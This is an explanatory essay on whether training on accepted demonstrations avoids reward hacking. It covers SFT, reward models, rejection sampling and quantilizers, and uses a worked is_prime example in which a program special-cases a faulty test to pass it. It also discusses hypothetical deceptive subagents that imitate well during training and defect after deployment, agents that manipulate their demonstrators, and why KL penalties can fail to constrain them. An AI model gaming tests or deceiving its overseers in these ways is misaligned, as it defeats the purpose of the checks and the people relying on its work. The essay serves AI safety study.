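# Whether training on accepted demonstrations instead of a learned reward avoids reward hacking

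## Background: copying examples and maximising a learned score

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a very large body of writing. This stage is called pretraining, and the resulting model continues whatever text it receives. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with more questions about capitals, as Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Getting it to answer questions or write working programs takes further training, which developers can do in two broad ways. They can collect good answers and train the model to reproduce them, or they can build a score for answers and train the model to produce answers that score highly.

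*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes copying examples as replicating behaviour that people find desirable, and maximising a learned score as uncovering the objective behind that behaviour and then optimising it. Someone who trains a model to summarise articles by copying supplies good summaries and never has to spell out what makes them good. Maximising a score requires a function that gives any summary a number, usually another trained model.

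Most developers use both methods, one after the other. In the recipe behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Lambert treats as the foundation of the field, the model first learned to copy roughly 10,000 examples. OpenAI then built a score from human comparisons on 33,000 prompts and trained the model to maximise that score on 31,000 more. The dispute is over the second step, because some researchers argue that a model trained only to copy has no score to cheat.

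### Copying examples

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, draws one and appends it to the text. Here $x$ is the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the output. The model in effect gives each possible output a probability, so researchers call it a policy and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters.

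A demonstration is a complete example of the behaviour to be copied, written by a person or generated by a model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts $\theta$ to make demonstrations more probable, by lowering this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each token of the demonstration adds to the loss the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. A token at probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 and one at 0.01 adds about 4.6, so the largest corrections come from tokens to which the model gave a low probability. The sum equals the negative log-probability of the whole demonstration. Pretraining uses the same loss. The main difference, Lambert explains, is that SFT excludes the prompt's tokens from the loss, so the model learns to answer users rather than imitate their questions. In robotics and control, the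 same method is called behaviour cloning.

This formula does not depend on what the model would have written by itself. During training, the model predicts the next token of someone else's text, given the earlier part of that text. This process does not involve sampling or grading the model's own outputs.

### Maximising a learned score

Good demonstrations cost a lot. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, give this as the reason for the second route: experts are expensive, and their examples cannot cover the full variety of what people prefer. So developers ask for comparisons as well. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, $y_c$ (chosen), over the other, $y_r$ (rejected). A reward model $r_\phi$, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, then learns to agree with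 these choices by lowering

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between the two scores into a probability that a judge prefers the first answer. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the loss drops to 0.13, and if it trails by 2, the loss rises to 2.13. The loss depends only on the gap, so a score of 7 is meaningful only relative to other scores.

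Reinforcement learning then trains the policy against the finished reward model. The objective is the expected score minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, typically after SFT. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero if both give every output the same probability, and it grows as the policy favours outputs that were rare under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy can move from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ to raise its score.

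The expectation is taken over outputs from the current policy, called on-policy data. The model writes several answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The method is attractive because the highest-scoring answer need not be one that a person has written or imagined, so the model can outdo its demonstrators. For the same reason, the model can learn to produce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Researchers have measured how true quality starts to fall when such training goes on too long, which is called overoptimisation.

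### One task with a faulty test

A small programming task illustrates both methods. It follows the design of *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which takes ordinary coding problems and alters a test so that it contradicts the written specification.

The specification calls for a function `is_prime(n)` that returns True if `n` is prime and False otherwise. Five unit tests each automatically check the function on one input. Four agree with the specification, but the fifth is wrong and passes only if `is_prime(7)` returns False. (This four-to-one ratio comes from the coding tasks in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026).) A program that looks for divisors in the usual way gives the right answer for 7, so it passes only the other four tests. A second program, identical except for an added line that returns False when `n` is 7, passes all five. Zhong and colleagues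 call this special-casing.

Suppose the score is the share of tests passed, which is 0.8 for the honest program and 1.0 for the special-cased one. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the model writes only these two programs, and initially writes the honest one 99% of the time. The policy that maximises the objective above multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the total is one. With $\beta = 0.2$, the special-cased program goes from 1% to about 3% of outputs. With $\beta = 0.05$ it reaches 36%, and with $\beta = 0.02$ it is above 99%. The KL penalty limits the shift towards the special-cased program but doesn't reverse it at any setting.

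The score in this version comes directly from the tests, without a learned model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) groups such automatic checkers with learned reward models because both are imperfect stand-ins for what developers want. A reward model can learn the same error if the people who compared programs looked at the test report and preferred the program with five passes. Even if every comparison was sound, it can give inaccurate scores to outputs unlike any that people compared.

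In SFT, a programmer writes the honest program, leaves the fifth test failing and adds a note about the conflict. Training raises the probability of that program, which lowers the probability of the special-cased program because these are the only two possibilities in this example. The tests never run during training, so the error in the fifth one has no effect.

This good result assumes that, before training began, somebody wrote the honest program and a person or system approved it. A reviewer who required five passes would have rejected it.

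### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high score or passes a check while defeating the purpose of the score or check. A single instance is called an exploit, and the added line about 7 is an example. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that the term covers several mechanisms, including exploiting a learned reward, exploiting visible tests and tampering with the environment in which a program runs, and it warns against combining them into one rate.

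Formal definitions compare two quantities, a proxy reward that training can use and a true reward that captures what the designers want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the pair hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

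where $J$ is the average reward that a policy collects. Always writing the honest program and always writing the special-cased one are two such policies. The condition is easy to meet. If every possible policy is allowed, including those that act at random, Skalse and colleagues prove that a pair escapes it only when one of the two rewards is constant. An exploit therefore exists almost everywhere in principle, and the practical matter is whether training leads a model to it.

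*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition closer to ordinary use. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The first condition rules out scores that never tracked the true reward. Test results meet this condition on ordinary programming work, where broken programs fail more tests than correct ones. Under the second condition, mediocre output does not count as hacking unless its true reward is lower than the base policy's.

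Some failures look similar to reward hacking but have other causes. If a model mistakenly writes a program that treats 1 as prime, the program breaks the specification but the mistake brings no benefit, so this is an ordinary error. A third kind of failure, learning the wrong goal, is harder to tell apart from hacking. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained in a simulated world to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert that always did so. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and collected one penalty after another. Training had rewarded only correct visits, but following the partner had worked just as well until then. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which they class as a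 failure of capability.

The same problem can arise in the coding task. Suppose a model trains only on problems whose tests are all sound. The goals "meet the specification" and "make the tests pass" then lead to the same programs. If the model has learned to make the tests pass, it will special-case the first faulty test it meets in use, even though every score in its training was correct. Demonstrations leave the same ambiguity. Shah and colleagues used no reward, only ten worked examples in a language model's prompt. Each example was an arithmetic expression with two unknowns whose values the model had to request. Given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model still asked "What's 6?"

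Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the synonyms or near relations of reward hacking. Separating the two is more useful here, because removing the score from training removes one possible cause of hacking but leaves the other in place. It is also useful to define hacking by the behaviour rather than its origin. If a model copied the line about 7 from a demonstration and writes a similar line for the next faulty test, it is exploiting that test and failing the person who needed the function, whether or not its own training included a score.

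### Three ways of using accepted examples

An accepted example is a demonstration that a person, a test or a model has approved for training, and the acceptance rule is whatever approves it. Three different procedures start from accepted examples, and an exploit can enter each at a different point.

**(a) A fixed set from outside the model.** People or another model write the demonstrations, an acceptance rule filters them, and SFT trains the policy to imitate those that pass. The policy's own outputs don't affect the data, so training cannot reinforce an exploit that the policy discovers. However, demonstrations can still exploit the acceptance rule before training starts. If a contractor special-cased the fifth test and the filter approved every program that passed all five, SFT will teach the special-casing as faithfully as it would have taught an honest solution. More generally, the collected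 examples may differ systematically from the behaviour that developers want, which is called curation bias.

**(b) Examples selected from the model's own outputs.** In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model writes many outputs, the acceptance rule keeps some, and SFT trains on those. The loss is the same as before, but the source of the examples makes a large difference. If the model that special-cases 1% of the time writes 1,000 programs for the faulty task, a rule that requires all five passes discards about 990 honest programs and keeps about ten, all of them exploits. A rule that requires four passes keeps all 1,000, so the share of exploits stays at about 1%. Exploits that the model happens to produce can therefore get through the acceptance rule during training, and repeated rounds give them repeated chances. Lambert classes rejection sampling with a reward model as the most basic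 technique of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which suggests that "copying" and "maximising a score" are not fully separate. Developers use it at scale. By his account, DeepSeek built a set of about 800,000 examples for its R1 model partly in this way.

**(c) A score learned from the examples.** Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, usually to train a policy against it. The data are demonstrations, as in the fixed set, but the policy maximises a score, as in the objective with the KL penalty. The policy can therefore exploit the learned score itself. For example, if every honest demonstration happened to include a note about conflicting tests, the inferred reward might be high for any program with such a note, even one that also special-cases the test. Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem that rewards learned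 by reward modelling or inverse reinforcement learning are perhaps best seen as aids to training a policy rather than specifications to optimise, though they add that their strict definition weakens this conclusion.

For each of the three, the claim that accepted examples avoid reward hacking has a strong form and a comparative form. Both concern the probability that a trained policy produces an exploit on tasks where one is available. In the strong form, training on accepted examples never raises this probability above the starting model's. In the comparative form, it may raise the probability, but by less than training the same starting model to maximise a learned score would for the same improvement in true quality. The improvement must be the same because a method that barely changes the model will also barely change its rate of exploits.

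## Conceptual arguments for and against the safety of imitation

Researchers who expect imitation to avoid reward hacking usually argue from the SFT loss, in four steps:

1. Developers fix the set of examples before training starts.
2. The loss depends only on the probabilities that the policy gives to those examples.
3. Nobody samples or scores the policy's own outputs during training, so those outputs cannot lower the loss.
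4. An unusual output therefore earns no credit, however highly a test or a reward model would have scored it.

The update rules show the difference from reinforcement learning. If $D$ is the set of examples, and leaving aside the KL penalty, the two methods move the parameters in these directions:

$$\text{SFT:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

$$\text{Reinforcement learning:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

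The expression $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction of change that makes the output $y$ more probable. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes $y$, and the score $r$ scales the update. If the policy writes the special-cased `is_prime`, its score of 1.0 produces a larger update than the honest program's 0.8, so the exploit becomes more probable relative to the honest program. In SFT, $y$ always comes from $D$, and there is no $r$.

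For a fixed set of examples the four steps hold, but they establish less than the claim that imitation avoids reward hacking. Averaged over the examples, the SFT loss equals

$$H(p_D) + D_{\text{KL}}(p_D \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

where $p_D$ is the distribution of outputs in the examples and $H(p_D)$ is its entropy, a constant that training cannot change. The loss is lowest when the policy produces each output as often as the examples do. If 5% of the accepted programs for the faulty task are special-cased, the best possible imitator special-cases 5% of the time. A model that started at 1% has become worse, so the strong form of the claim fails for any set of examples like this one.

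Training on accepted demonstrations can also make an exploit more common on prompts that no demonstration covers, even if the exploit never lowered the loss. The same parameters produce the answers to every prompt, so an update for one example also shifts the answers to these uncovered prompts, and the loss doesn't measure those shifts.

### Incentives to exploit a helper model

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, gives a broader version of the argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). He separates the main system, which developers intend to deploy, from helper models that train or check it, such as reward models. Gleave expects helpers to have exploitable weaknesses, because researchers keep finding them even in very strong systems. For example, his group trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games,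 using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

If reward models are similarly fragile, the danger depends on whether training pushes the main system towards their weak points. Gleave rates several methods on this:

| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward, including inverse reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
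| Scalable oversight (AI systems help people to judge the main system) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning, including SFT | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification (an imitator answers harder questions by consulting copies of itself, and a new model learns from the result) | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools, which check the main system without training it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

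Gleave makes clear that these ratings are subjective, and he measured none of them. He gives an imitator and a reward-maximiser the same rating for ability, so imitation's supposedly lower risk comes entirely from the incentive. Inverse reinforcement learning is in the top row because the policy still trains against a learned score.

Gleave thinks the closest thing to reward hacking in imitation is overfitting, where the model learns accidental details of the examples along with the behaviour they illustrate. He calls this "a relatively benign failure mode", which is true if the details are harmless, such as a favourite variable name, but not if a few demonstrations special-case a test and the model learns when to do the same. Gleave also acknowledges a different possible failure, in which the trained model develops objectives of its own, and he accepts that imitation limits the model to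 about human performance.

In an online discussion among alignment researchers, one participant argued that an imitator won't deliberately do what its demonstrator wouldn't do, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) may find creative and harmful ways to collect reward. This is a reasonable summary of the incentive argument, but it covers only deliberate behavior. An imitator that has learned the wrong pattern can still produce an exploit that no demonstrator intended. And if the demonstrator would special-case a failing test under deadline pressure, the principle offers no protection against the imitator doing the same.

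### When an imitator can change the people it copies

Daniel Filan objected to Gleave's account of imitation, arguing that an imitator that acts in the world while it is still learning could hack the imitation objective itself. It could imitate people poorly for a short time while it installed surveillance or made them more predictable, so that it could imitate them more accurately afterwards. Filan still thought he probably agreed that imitation was less risky than the alternatives.

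Gleave replied that this depends on where the comparison data come from. If the dataset is fixed, the scheme fails for two reasons. The demonstrators did not install cameras, so the loss penalises installing them. Changing people's behaviour would not reduce the loss either, because the loss still uses demonstrations from before the change.

Gleave conceded the point for another arrangement, in which reinforcement learning rewards the policy for doing what a human labeller would choose in the same situation. Suppose a coding agent earns one point whenever its action matches the labeller's choice. In a messy project, where several edits are reasonable, it matches 60% of the time, so its expected score over 21 steps is 12.6 points. If it spends one step deleting the difficult part of the project, it earns nothing for that step, but it may match 95% of the time over the remaining 20 steps, when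 only routine edits are left. Its expected score is then 19 points. Gleave thought that an agent would struggle to discover this strategy by trial and error, but that one with a good understanding of its own situation quite probably could.

So an objective described as "do what the person would do" can be hacked if the policy's actions influence the comparison, but not otherwise. Gleave added that even with a fixed dataset, a model might adopt a goal like "act as people around me are acting now", which would favour manipulation even though the loss never did. This matters little if such goals rarely arise, and most of the theoretical dispute is about how likely they are.

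### The argument from resemblance to people

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) address a much larger risk than reward hacking. They argue that an advanced system trained to imitate people would probably neither take control of humanity nor cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had it. A system that did both would be a terrible imitation of any person and easy to tell apart from one, but they expect that "an advanced imitation learner will likely imitate humans well".

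Critics replied that the absence of examples also weakens the case for safety. There are no data on how a person behaves after suddenly acquiring power over everyone else, so we can only guess how a faithful imitator would behave in that position. Some people in that position would surely subjugate the rest. A defender of the paper answered that few of them would want everybody dead, since there would be nobody left to rule or to admire them. The defender added that many imitators would probably exist at once, with none becoming all-powerful overnight. This reply makes extinction look less likely, but it relies on assumptions about human motives and about how AI spreads through the economy that don't follow from the imitation objective.

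The argument that imitation is safe because no human has ever taken over the world is harder to extend to reward hacking. Resembling people rules out only conduct that people never engage in, and people do game checks. The argument would need the premise that no programmer has ever special-cased a test, which is false of programmers in general, though it could be true of a carefully chosen group.

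### Goal-directed processes inside an imitator

Cohen and Hutter spend most of their paper on six opposing arguments. Most of these describe a part of the trained model that pursues its own goal and takes over the model's behaviour. Two of them are the most directly relevant to how developers use imitation in practice.

Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that if a flexible model that prefers simple explanations is trained to predict human decisions, it should learn something close to the process behind those decisions, including planning. But he doesn't expect the model to learn exactly the correct process, so imitation "might produce an AI which implements an unaligned planning process". For example, a person might plan only so many steps ahead, or be satisfied once a goal is met well enough, and the model might learn the planning without the limit. Krueger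 was tentative, allowing that mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless and that developers could prevent planning by restricting the kinds of model they train.

Cohen and Hutter restate the worry in terms of simplicity. "Accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so a model might learn the first, and the optimal way to accomplish X may involve seizing control of everything useful. They answer that a predictor has to account for its whole dataset. A model that acts like a person in most contexts and like a perfect optimiser in a few special ones would be an oddly complicated explanation of data that people produced. A pure optimiser would be a simple explanation of a dataset made up only of optimal actions, but people cannot recognise optimal actions well enough to build one, and no one has ever planned so thoroughly that they took over the world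 to make sure of succeeding.

In an earlier exchange about Krueger's post, a critic had made a similar argument about a Bayesian predictor, which weighs every hypothesis by how well it predicts the data. Such a predictor would immediately discard the hypothesis "this person is a ruthless superhuman planner", because the observed person never behaves like one. Krueger called this a very good argument but answered that neural networks may learn differently, in jumps. A model might suddenly learn to plan in general and only later learn the human limits on planning, and it could be dangerous in between. He gave no evidence that this happens, and his answer applies more to a model partway through training than to a finished one.

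The critic also left one possibility standing, namely a human-like planner with a slightly wrong goal. For reward hacking this is the important one, and the rebuttal about world domination doesn't touch it. Take two hypotheses about the programmer who wrote the demonstrations:

- $H_{\text{spec}}$: the programmer tries to meet the specification.
- $H_{\text{test}}$: the programmer tries to make the tests pass.

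Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H_{\text{spec}} \mid D)}{P(H_{\text{test}} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_{\text{spec}})}{P(D \mid H_{\text{test}})} \times \frac{P(H_{\text{spec}})}{P(H_{\text{test}})}$$

On tasks with sound tests, both hypotheses predict the same programs, so the first fraction on the right equals 1, and even ten thousand such demonstrations leave the odds unchanged. A single task with a faulty test, on which the programmer writes the honest program, can change them. If $H_{\text{spec}}$ gave that program a probability of 0.99 and $H_{\text{test}}$ gave it 0.01, the odds shift by a factor of 99 towards the right goal. A neural network doesn't apply Bayes' rule explicitly, but the same point about data applies. Cohen and Hutter's appeal to the whole dataset helps only if the dataset includes tasks on which the two goals lead to different programs.

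The other argument concerns deception. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the word "mesa-optimization" for cases where a trained model "is itself an optimizer", meaning roughly that it searches for ways to achieve some objective. They asked when this happens and "what will its objective be", since it may differ from the loss used in training.

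Cohen and Hutter adapt Hubinger and colleagues' argument about deception to imitation. They describe two kinds of model that could fit the demonstrations equally well. One simulates what a person would do and outputs that. The other contains a subagent, a goal-directed part that has worked out that it is in training. The subagent makes the model imitate people accurately for now, so that training won't alter its parameters, and plans to pursue its own goal after deployment. Both models have the same loss during training because their outputs are the same. Cohen and Hutter point out that Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deception might happen, and gave examples from reinforcement learning rather than imitation.

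Cohen and Hutter reply that the subagent would need elaborate beliefs, for instance that it runs on a computer on Earth, that the world will continue after the next parameter update, and that a later version of the model will still be itself. They argue that training is unlikely to produce these beliefs because none of them helps to predict the next human action.

Their second reply is that the subagent contributes nothing during training that a fixed "yes" would not. Another part of the network must compute what a person would do, and the subagent only approves the result. Training adjusts the subagent's parameters along with all the others, and the subagent cannot steer those adjustments because its only useful choice is to approve. Its parameters should gradually shift towards more useful work. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to identify the subjects of images and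 the artists in audio recordings, then gradually loses its skill with audio if training continues on images alone.

They themselves call this reply "not a knockdown argument". It depends on the network's design, and it becomes more complicated if the same parameters serve both the subagent and the part that imitates. It also suggests that training would tend to weaken a deceptive process, but not how quickly. Fine-tuning can be short, so a process that already existed after pretraining might survive it largely intact. The reply does weaken the idea that imitation would create a deceptive process from nothing.

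In 2016, Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, argued that a sufficiently thorough predictor might consider the hypothesis that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data on purpose and will insert a deliberate error once somebody relies on the predictions. Cohen and Hutter reply that the predictor always has a simpler hypothesis that produces the same data without the beings. They also report that Christiano considered it possible, rather than likely, that his argument is correct for the systems people will build. The argument has little bearing on a model fine-tuned on a few thousand programs.

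### How good the imitation has to be

All of these rebuttals assume a capable imitator. A bad imitator may be unlikely to cause extinction for a different reason, since taking over the world is difficult and a clumsy copy of a person would presumably fail. Incompetence gives no comparable protection against reward hacking, because exploiting a faulty test takes one extra line of code, which even a bad imitator can easily write.

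"Good imitation" also needs a definition. In a discussion of Krueger's post, one defender of imitation suggested that an imitator is good if no judge from a given class, with given information, could tell it from the person in a given range of situations. Krueger's side doubted that anyone would build systems to this standard in time for it to matter. SFT also doesn't directly optimize for this standard. It reduces an average loss, which can be low even when the imitator has a serious fault in a rare situation.

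Suppose faulty tests occur in 1% of coding tasks and the demonstrators always respond honestly. An imitator that special-cases the tests in half of the faulty tasks has an extra loss of $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69$ on each of these tasks. The average over all tasks is about 0.007 per program, which a developer watching the loss could easily miss. If the examples include no faulty tests, the extra loss is zero. On long tasks, the imitator's small errors can also lead it into situations that no demonstration covers.

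*Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* describes an imitation learner that considers several plausible models of the demonstrator and consults the real one whenever those models disagree about the probabilities of its actions. On the faulty `is_prime` task, $H_{\text{spec}}$ and $H_{\text{test}}$ disagree sharply, so the learner would ask for help. The method puts a mathematical bound on how much a hidden optimiser could accomplish, though the paper does not claim that eliminating such optimisers will be easy in practice. Ordinary SFT has no step for consulting the demonstrator, and it produces a single policy that answers even when the examples don't show which model of the demonstrator is right.

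Even a good imitator may be a weak safeguard when developers use it to constrain a reinforcement learning policy. In RLHF, the KL penalty ties the policy to a reference model that learned by prediction. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue that such a penalty doesn't reliably control a reinforcement learning agent when the reference model is a Bayesian predictor. Part of the difficulty is that a predictor that is unsure what a person would do must leave some probability for things the person would never do. In the coding example, if it leaves 1% for the special-cased program, a policy that always writes that program has a KL divergence of $\log 100 \approx 4.6$. With $\beta = 0.02$, the penalty is 0.09, less than half of the 0.2 that the exploit gains in score. Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with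 "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

Critics of Cohen and Hutter also argue that people go on learning as they work, while a policy with fixed parameters has copied only what they did up to a certain date. A system able to carry out a long research project would need something that keeps updating its parameters. The critics give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Training another model to copy AlphaZero at one moment is easy, but copying the process that takes it from a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, to 3500 is much harder. If developers use reinforcement learning to provide this continued learning, they bring back a score, and the safety argument for pure imitation no longer covers the resulting system.

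### Comparing the methods at equal usefulness

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, thinks it "probably false" that a model trained with RLHF is more dangerous than an equally useful model trained by imitation. He says that the question is complicated and that he is uncertain, but he suspects the differences are small and wants experiments to settle it. His judgement is about danger in general rather than how often exploits occur, and he doesn't argue for it in detail. Cohen and Hutter take nearly the opposite view of advanced systems, and want regulators to treat imitators differently from agents that plan over the long term.

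A pure imitator may be safer partly because Gleave's ceiling limits what it can achieve, and comparing methods at the same level of usefulness removes that advantage. To outperform the demonstrators, developers have to optimize for better outputs, for example by sampling many and keeping the best, which may bring back part of the incentive to exploit a helper.

A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* described a case in which two models are equally useful. Developers train the first by reinforcement learning, with a reward from a probe that reads the model's internal activations and estimates whether it is being truthful. They then train the second to copy the first one's outputs until the two match almost perfectly. The commenter expects the first model to score higher on the probe for truthfulness, because only its internals were trained to produce a high score. On that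 view, the second model doesn't learn whatever the first learned about fooling the probe through its activations. It would still learn any exploit that appears in the outputs, such as a line of code added to pass a faulty test.

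## When selecting accepted examples amounts to maximising a reward

The four-step argument for imitation starts with a set of examples that developers fix before training. This first step fails in rejection-sampling fine-tuning because the examples come from the model's own attempts. The acceptance rule acts as a reward by determining which attempts enter the data, so the model still has something to exploit even though no score multiplies the update.

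### From an acceptance rule to a reward

Take a single prompt. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if the rule accepts output $y$ and 0 if it rejects it, and let $\pi_0$ be the model that writes the attempts. The acceptance rate $a$ is the probability that the rule accepts an attempt by $\pi_0$. With enough attempts, the accepted ones follow the distribution

$$p_+(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,A(y)}{a}$$

Now treat $A$ as a reward. The expected reward $J(\theta)$ of a policy is the probability that the rule accepts what it writes. If $\pi_0$ can produce every output that the rule would accept, then

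$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,A(y) = a\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_+}\!\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. (For the numbers 1 and 3, the first is 0.69 and the second 0.55.) Applying it here gives

$$\log J(\theta) \;\ge\; \log a + \mathbb{E}_{p_+}[\log \pi_\theta(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{p_+}[\log \pi_0(y)]$$

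Only the middle term depends on $\theta$, and it is the negative of the SFT loss on the accepted examples. Lowering the loss therefore raises a lower bound on the probability of acceptance. The right-hand side simplifies to $-D_{\text{KL}}(p_+ \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, so a policy that matches the accepted examples perfectly has $J = 1$, which means the rule accepts all of the policy's outputs.

This is the central result of *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025). Qin and Springenberg credit the underlying connection to much older work in robotics and control. Their proof uses a different inequality, $x \ge 1 + \log x$, and they stress that the resulting bound loosens as the policy moves away from the model that generated the attempts. If 31.2% of the attempts are accepted, for example, their bound guarantees only 67.5% acceptance for a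 policy that matches the accepted examples perfectly, although its actual rate is 100%. Training still pushes the policy towards acceptance even when the bound is loose.

At the start of a round, when $\pi_\theta$ still equals $\pi_0$, the reinforcement learning update with reward $A$ is the SFT update on the accepted examples multiplied by $a$. Both methods therefore move the parameters in the same direction at first, and their directions differ only as the policy changes while the examples stay the same.

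The reward here is acceptance, which may not match what the developers want. If the rule accepts a program that special-cases a test, that program gets the full reward of 1.

### How far one round can move the model

Suppose that training is exact, meaning that the policy ends the round with the same distribution as the accepted examples. The new policy is then $\pi_1 = p_+$, which is the original model conditioned on acceptance. Since $A(y)$ is never more than 1,

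$$\pi_1(y) \le \frac{\pi_0(y)}{a}$$

No output can become more than $1/a$ times as probable. If the rule accepts half of all attempts, no output's probability can more than double. The same limit applies to whole categories of output, and to rules with some randomness, such as a reviewer who approves a certain kind of answer 70% of the time.

In ordinary reward maximisation, a policy trained without a penalty puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the original model would have written that output only once in a billion attempts.

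Jessica Taylor had proposed a similar restraint called a quantilizer, which ranks the outputs of a trusted distribution by a score and draws at random from the top fraction $q$ instead of always taking the best. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, which expands on her paper, points out that a natural way to build one is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model. One exact round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning does this if the rule accepts every output above a cut-off score, and $q$ is then the acceptance rate. The round makes no output more than $1/q$ times as likely as before, which also limits harm. If $c(y) \ge 0$ is the harm done by output $y$, the average harm after the round is at most $1/q$ times the average before it, whatever errors the score contains.

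This protects against exploits that are rare compared with the acceptance rate. If the model would write a disastrous program once in a million attempts and the rule keeps the top 10%, that program can rise to at most one in 100,000 outputs. The limit doesn't help in the faulty `is_prime` task when the rule requires all five passes. The acceptance rate there is 1%, so an output can become up to 100 times more common, and the special-cased program goes from 1% of outputs to 100%.

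*When to use quantilization* compares quantilizers with plain imitation and concludes that selection is better only if there is a "sweet-spot of actions that are pretty common but substantially outperform imitation". A strict acceptance rule on a hard task falls far short of this condition, because honest successes are rare and exploits may make up much of the accepted examples.

Repeating the selection multiplies the limits on how much more probable an output can become. A developer who keeps the best tenth of the model's attempts, trains on them, and then keeps the best tenth of the new model's attempts has in effect kept the best hundredth of the original ones. After three rounds, the developer has in effect kept the best thousandth, and an output can be up to 1,000 times more probable than it was at the start.

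### Closeness in KL divergence is a weaker safeguard

One exact round with a yes-or-no rule moves the policy a KL divergence of exactly $\log(1/a)$ from the original model, where $a$ is the acceptance rate. But a small KL divergence does not guarantee that every output stays near its original probability, because KL divergence is an average and a large increase in one output's probability can account for all of it.

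With an acceptance rate of 31.2%, one round of training on accepted examples gives a KL divergence of 1.16 from the original model and can raise the probability of an exploit from one in a million to about three in a million. A policy that wrote the same exploit 10% of the time and otherwise behaved like the original model would have a KL divergence of only 1.06, even though the exploit would be 100,000 times more likely.

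A second difficulty is that developers want to limit a policy's distance from people, but the distance they can measure is from a model that imitates people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen and colleagues' paper on KL penalties) shows that the measured distance can be tiny while the other is infinite. The imitator from the earlier example gives 1% probability to a special-cased program that no programmer would write. The KL divergence from the programmers to the imitator, which imitation training reduces, is only 0.01. A policy identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the programmers, because it sometimes does what they never do.

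The paper's main theorem concerns situations that have never come up before. It assumes an idealised Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about the demonstrator, and any event that has not yet happened.
2. Build a second hypothesis that makes the same predictions until the event and afterwards predicts near-optimal pursuit of the reward.
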